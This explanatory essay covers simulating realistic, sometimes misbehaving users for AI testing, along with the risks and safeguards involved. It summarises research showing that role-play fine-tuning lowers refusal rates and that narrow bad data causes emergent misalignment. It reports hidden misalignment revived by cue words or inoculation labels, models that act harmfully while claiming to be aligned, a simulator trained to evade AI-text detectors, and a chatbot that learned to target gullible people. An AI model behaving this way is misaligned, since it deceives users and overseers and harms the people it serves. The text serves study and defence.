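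One of their examples is a driver approaching slower traffic. A rational driver merges and stays in the lane whether or not she likes to drive fast, so her behavior doesn't show which she prefers. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, while one who doesn't like it stays in the lane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the short-sighted driver passes 80 percent of the time if she likes speed and 10 percent if she doesn't. If both preferences were equally likely, seeing her pass raises the probability that she likes speed from 50 to 89 percent (0.8/0.9).

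The programs in these experiments were given the type and strength of the bias, which nobody knows for a real person. But Chan and colleagues found some evidence that programs given the right type did better than programs using the usual assumption, even when the strength was slightly wrong.

A model of human behavior that leaves out people's faults is dangerous when a program uses it to interpret people. If the model contains only people who do their taxes on time, and Tom does his late, the program can only explain the delay by supposing that he wanted it. The program needs an accurate model of how Tom behaves and a separate model of what he would want it to help him do.

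### Who sets the standard?

Each of these uses requires somebody to decide what counts as good conduct, and much can depend on that decision. In three of the near-crashes, for example, the regulation's fixed-step model of a competent and careful driver crashed and its proportional model didn't. An automated car that crashed in the same three situations would have an excuse only under the fixed-step model.

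Outsiders will find it hard to judge which model is right. According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation doesn't explain why it uses those values for the fixed-step model, although a separate document from the Japanese car industry gives some background. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists a 2021 submission by two industry groups, CLEPA and OICA, about their concerns with a proposed performance model. Manufacturers know a lot about braking, but they benefit from a lenient test. Waymo has the same conflict of interest when it chooses how quickly its reference driver reacts.

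Testers who agree on a driver model can still reach different assessments of the same system. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the numbers testers use to describe a cut-in also affect the assessment, and that the size of this effect depends on the driver model and the criteria for passing.

Standards for personal choices are even harder to set, because no regulator can say what Tom ought to want. Describing his delay as a mistake means favoring what he wanted when he planned the work over what he wants when he has to do it. Most people would probably accept that, but they may agree less about someone who spends his savings on travel instead of a pension. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational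 and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Asking Tom is obviously better than watching him, but his answer may depend on when and how someone asks. An assistant could ask him well before the deadline, tell him what it plans to do and let him overrule it. That doesn't prove which of his answers is right, but it leaves the decision with him instead of with whoever programmed the assistant.

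When people disagree about a standard, developers can at least keep it separate from the record of what people do. A faithful model of drivers at stop signs can show how many stop completely, how many slow to 2 miles per hour and how many don't slow down at all. A regulator can count everything except a full stop as a violation, and a critic of the law can count only the last group. If the developer has deleted the rolling stops, neither can check how the choice of standard changes the number of violations.

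## What harm can a faithful model do, and how is it contained?

A developer who stores a record of how people misbehave may go on to train a model that acts it out. The bad behavior could then spread to an assistant built from the same model. Someone could also use the simulated people to deceive real ones, and the model's output could include private details about people whose words were in the training data.

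### Does playing a villain make a model less safe?

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.5 percent of a standard set of 520 harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.8 percent on average. The copy playing Freddy Krueger, a killer from horror films, refused only 23.5 percent, and the copy playing the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9 percent.

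Even the Hawking model lost nearly ten points, so some of the damage probably comes from fine-tuning in general. The experiment also doesn't test spillover in the strict sense, which is how an assistant that can play Freddy Krueger answers harmful requests when it isn't playing him. Each copy played its character all the time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, trained models on dialogue from many characters, raising the villains' share from 0 to 50 percent. As that share rose, the models did worse on multiple-choice questions about offensiveness and bias, but better at imitating their characters' knowledge and style. Multiple-choice answers are only a rough guide to what a model would write.

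It matters if a model stops refusing dangerous requests, because working instructions for a bomb are equally dangerous whichever character the model is playing when it gives them. But a model can play an abusive customer without giving such instructions, so a builder can try to make it rude while preserving its refusals.

In simplified terms, Zhao and colleagues' remedy compares how much the probability of each training example rises under two prompts, one that describes the character and one that also includes unsafe guidelines. If the unsafe prompt raises the probability more, training penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior on that example. Across ten characters, the refusal rate was 76.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 92.5 percent with the new method, with about the same role-play score. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen examples achieved two thirds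 of that gain. However, the role-play score measures word overlap with reference answers, so it doesn't establish that the villains stayed convincing.

### Misconduct that spreads from one task to others

Training a model on a narrower kind of bad data can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

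The training data that causes this effect has mostly been unlike ordinary human behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance that they had GPT-4o write. They also tried flawed data written by people, including 6,000 insecure functions from real software and wrong answers to math questions. Among the models that stayed coherent after this training, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned.

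The starting model also matters. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, and some harmless human-written data raised that rate as much as threefold. The increase occurred only in kinds of misconduct the model had already shown.

Those human-written examples were mostly mistakes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested darker material. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to misconduct, and found many stories about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned models on three kinds of question-and-answer pairs. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B at the settings that produced the most misaligned answers:

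| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, lightly cleaned | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from random pages | 4.0% | under 10% |

Web pages make poor answers to questions, so the human text may have failed partly because of its format. Still, a builder who needs to simulate rude customers may be safer training on real customers' messages than on rude messages invented by a chat model. This conclusion is tentative because these experiments trained models to answer users. A user simulator learns to write the user's side, which may affect the assistant's side differently.

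One explanation is that a model learns patterns for malicious characters from its original training text, and narrow bad data strengthens them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad data share. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model without the bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. The resulting character can be inconsistent, however. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Another explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes, is that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad at one task.

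Mixing bad training examples with many good ones can leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when one question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers to it were misaligned. Later training on harmless conversations can also leave misalignment that is easy to miss. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task, about ten times the rate without that cue. That rate is still low, but a test without the cue would have missed most of the misalignment.

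### Convincing simulated people in the wrong hands

Fraudsters and harassers could use a faithful user simulator to pose as many different people in writing, and one of the most convincing simulators is cheap to run. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) rewarded their simulator, UserLM-2.0, for fooling a detector that they retrained every 25 steps. In the final tests, 71.8 percent of its conversations got past at least one of three detectors, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the chat models they prompted to act as users. Producing 100 conversations that both got past at least one detector and stayed on task cost an estimated $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

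That comparison overstates how much a fraudster would gain. Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model, cost $14.79 per 100 successful conversations because only 1.6 percent of its conversations succeeded. If nobody checks whether the customer is human, the fraudster can use the other 98.4 percent too, and 100 conversations cost about 24 cents. Fake customers were already cheap, and the faithful simulator helps most where a detector checks for them.

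Detectors can still work if they have examples to learn from. One trained specifically to recognize UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4 percent probability of being real, compared with 96.4 percent for conversations written by people. Publishing a simulator gives defenders those examples, although a fraudster could retrain a private copy. Gul and colleagues didn't test whether UserLM-2.0 could deceive a human victim, and the model learned from conversations with chatbots, so its usefulness for scams is uncertain. A shop would do better to check a refund claim against its order records than to judge whether the writing sounds human.

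Manipulators can also practice on simulated people. El and Zou trained a model to sell to simulated customers, and its pitches then did better with real people too. But Williams and colleagues also used simulated users to discover that a chatbot could learn to single out gullible people. Withholding such simulations from everyone would therefore also hinder the researchers who look for manipulation.

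### The people in the data

Consent to the collection of a chat may not extend to everything a builder does with it. *WildChat* (2024), whose conversations were used to build several of the simulators in earlier sections, gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to anonymous collection of their chats. They didn't necessarily expect those chats to be used to simulate difficult customers. Consent is more doubtful for *sharetrawl*, which contains 244,484 conversations, some with toxic output, that people had made public through share links. Someone who sends a friend a link to a chat may not expect a stranger to train a model on it.

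People who download *sharetrawl* must agree not to redistribute it and to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed. Deleting the text does not change a model already trained on it. Training UserLM-8B took 227 hours on four graphics processors, according to Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card*, so retraining after each removal would take more than nine days.

Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on real users' messages may repeat private information. Preventing this conflicts with fidelity, because real customers do type their addresses and order numbers. A builder can avoid most of the conflict by replacing those details with invented ones before training, so the simulated customer can still give an address without revealing a real customer's.

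A model of a real person can also attribute to that person things they never said. The Hawking model that Zhao and colleagues trained, for example, failed to refuse about 11 percent of harmful requests. An invented character avoids this, but may still reflect badly on an ethnic group if the builder gives an abusive customer that ethnicity.

### What to do with the bad examples

The available precautions preserve different amounts of realism:

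| Precaution | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting bad examples | Ordinary behavior | Misbehavior, and sometimes the ability to recognize it |
| Giving them less weight | Some misbehavior | The correct rate |
| Labeling them | Both kinds of behavior | A risk that similar prompts act as the label |
| A separate simulator | Full realism | A second model to train and maintain |
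| Restricted access | Full realism for approved users | Outside checks and reuse |
| Logging and review | Full realism | Staff time, and logs that need protection |

Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 only on the non-toxic part of WildChat, so it is poorly suited to simulating abusive customers. Deleting toxic conversations can also waste good data. Suppose each message in a ten-message conversation has an independent 2 percent chance of being abusive. Deleting every conversation with an abusive message would remove about 18 percent of conversations to get rid of the 2 percent of messages that are abusive. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) makes the same objection about training examples that contain both good and bad behavior.

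Removing toxic text from training data can also make a model worse at recognizing toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on filtered text wrote fewer toxic passages but were worse at identifying them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text recognized it better. They initially wrote more of it, but it was easier to suppress afterward. That benefit may shrink if the share of toxic text becomes too large, so the finding does not justify keeping all toxic text.

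Filtering doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment either. *Alignment Pretraining* tested models trained on filtered text and on extra text about well-behaved AI, and all of them became misaligned after narrow training on bad advice.

A gentler option is to give bad examples less weight. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) tested this as one of several ways to use a score $R(x)$ that rates how acceptable a passage $x$ is. Each passage counts in training in proportion to $e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a harsher penalty. This is the same factor that made misbehavior too rare in the RLHF example. Reweighting therefore trains the simulator to produce misbehavior too rarely, and it provides no setting that restores the right rate.

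Labeling the training text lets developers steer a model away from toxic output. In the method that Korbak and colleagues found best overall, a classifier rated every sentence, and the researchers put one marker before the acceptable sentences and another before the toxic ones. To generate text, they started with the acceptable marker. The model's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training, and it did about as well on other language tasks. Marking individual sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents.

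For a simulator, the labels separate two things that ordinary training mixes:

$$p(x)=P(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad})+P(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good})$$

The builder can set $P(\text{bad})$ to the real rate, or raise it for a stress test, without retraining. Korbak and colleagues wanted to avoid toxic text, so they didn't check whether the marker for bad text produced realistic abuse. Their labels also depended on the classifier's accuracy. If it misses a politely worded threat, the threat stays among the good examples.

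### Labels that leak

*Inoculation prompting* is a similar method that uses an instruction instead of a marker. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and others trained a model on feedback that rewarded playful, brief answers. When the training prompts told the model to be brief, it kept nearly all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

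The same technique nearly eliminated the broad misconduct that came from training on insecure code. But Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, perhaps because it had described a malicious assistant rather than the coding habit. A builder who labels abusive calls should therefore check that the simulator is abusive only when the label is present, as well as checking that it has not become broadly malicious.

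The wrong prompts can also trigger the labeled behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction about playing unexpected characters. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction and nearly always did with it. An instruction *not* to play unexpected characters also led them to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label, but merely mentioning a simulation in the prompt raised measured misalignment from 0.21 to 0.43 on one set of questions.

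Screening prompts for suspicious words may not solve this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal state predicted better than a prompt's wording whether the prompt would bring a behavior back. The protection is also weaker in some kinds of training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation only partly prevents models from learning to exploit their reward in reinforcement learning.

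Labels are useful for controlling a simulator because they bring back bad behavior on request. But they don't make it safe to use the same model as an assistant that talks to customers, since a phrase could accidentally trigger that behavior.

### Separation, access and logs

Keeping the simulator and the assistant as separate models is the most direct protection against spillover, because training one doesn't change the other. It also doesn't make the simulator less realistic. Spillover is still possible if a team trains its assistant on conversations with the simulator. The team should train only on the assistant's side of those conversations, after reviewing what the simulator provoked it to say. It should leave out the simulator's side because even harmless-looking text can carry traits from one model to another, as Vetter and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work.

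Access restrictions can apply to the data, the model or both. Anyone who wants the toxic conversations in *WildChat-4.8M-Full* has to explain in detail why they need them, and the maintainers reject vague reasons such as "for research purposes". The full collection has 4,743,336 conversations, and the non-toxic version that Gul and colleagues started from has 3,199,860, so about a third are restricted. This protects against casual misuse, but it also makes the sanitized version the easy choice for anyone building a simulator.

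Restrictions on a model work only as long as its owner controls the copies. A company that hosts a simulator can stop serving abusive users and have reviewers check its logs for people who practice scams or try to extract private information. Once people have downloaded the model, the company can't recall it or see how they use it.

Reading logs is better for finding common problems than rare ones. If a simulator repeats a real phone number in one conversation out of 10,000, a person who reads 300 conversations has only a 3 percent chance of seeing it. An automatic search can cover every conversation. Korbak and colleagues used one to find email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers in generated text. The logs can contain the same private details as the output, so they need protection too.

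### What builders tell their users

Builders who release simulators mostly try to limit harm by describing the intended use. Microsoft offers UserLM-8b to researchers who evaluate assistants, and advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing. Its model card lists invented requirements, bias and security weaknesses as risks, but not impersonation or the repetition of users' private details. A saved copy of the card shows 3,467 downloads in the previous month.

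*Qwen3 8B usersim dpo*, which simulates retail and airline customers, has a similar statement that it is for testing agents and isn't an assistant. Featherless' *HumanLM-Opinion* (2026), a hosting company's page for a simulator from Stanford, suggests using it for research, content testing and AI alignment. The page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which also permits commercial use.

These statements help an honest developer avoid using a simulator as a customer service agent, but they will do little to stop a fraudster. A warning on a public download works only if the reader chooses to heed it, whereas the application form for WildChat's toxic conversations at least requires someone to judge the request before granting access.

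### Choosing abusive callers for a support agent

Suppose a broadband company wants to know how its new support agent copes with abuse. It has transcripts of 100,000 calls, and its staff have found abuse in 2,000 of them.

The team should first ask whether it needs to train anything. If it only wants to know whether the agent sticks to the refund policy after an insult, employees can write 200 abusive lines and a program can insert them into simulated calls. This uses nobody's records and creates no abusive model. But a prewritten line can't respond to what the agent says, so it won't show whether the agent can calm a caller down. The team also wants to know that, so it decides to train a simulator.

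The team uses the real abusive calls and ordinary ones as data, provided the company has permission to use the recordings this way. Real calls show what provokes people, and the evidence on emergent misalignment gives some reason to prefer them to abuse written by a chat model. The team replaces names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones, and labels individual messages instead of deleting whole calls.

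The simulator gets its own copy of an open base model and runs on a test server that can reach only the agent being tested, not telephone lines, email or the live customer chat. The agent doesn't learn from the transcripts. Only the testing team can use the simulator, and the company publishes its test results but not the model.

The label lets the team make 20 percent of the test calls abusive instead of the real 2 percent. Suppose the agent fails 15 percent of the abusive calls and 4 percent of the ordinary ones, or 6.2 percent overall. After weighting the results back to the real mix, the company should expect the agent to fail about 4.2 percent of real calls, if the simulated callers behave like real ones. It also learns that abuse nearly quadruples the risk of failure.

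To check for leaks, the team planted 50 invented account numbers in the training data, several times each. It now searches every simulated call for them, and for anything else that looks like a personal detail from the original recordings. If it finds nothing in 3,000 calls, the true leak rate is probably below one in 1,000, but at that rate a million calls could still reveal 1,000 private details. The team therefore keeps the model private and deletes it after the tests.
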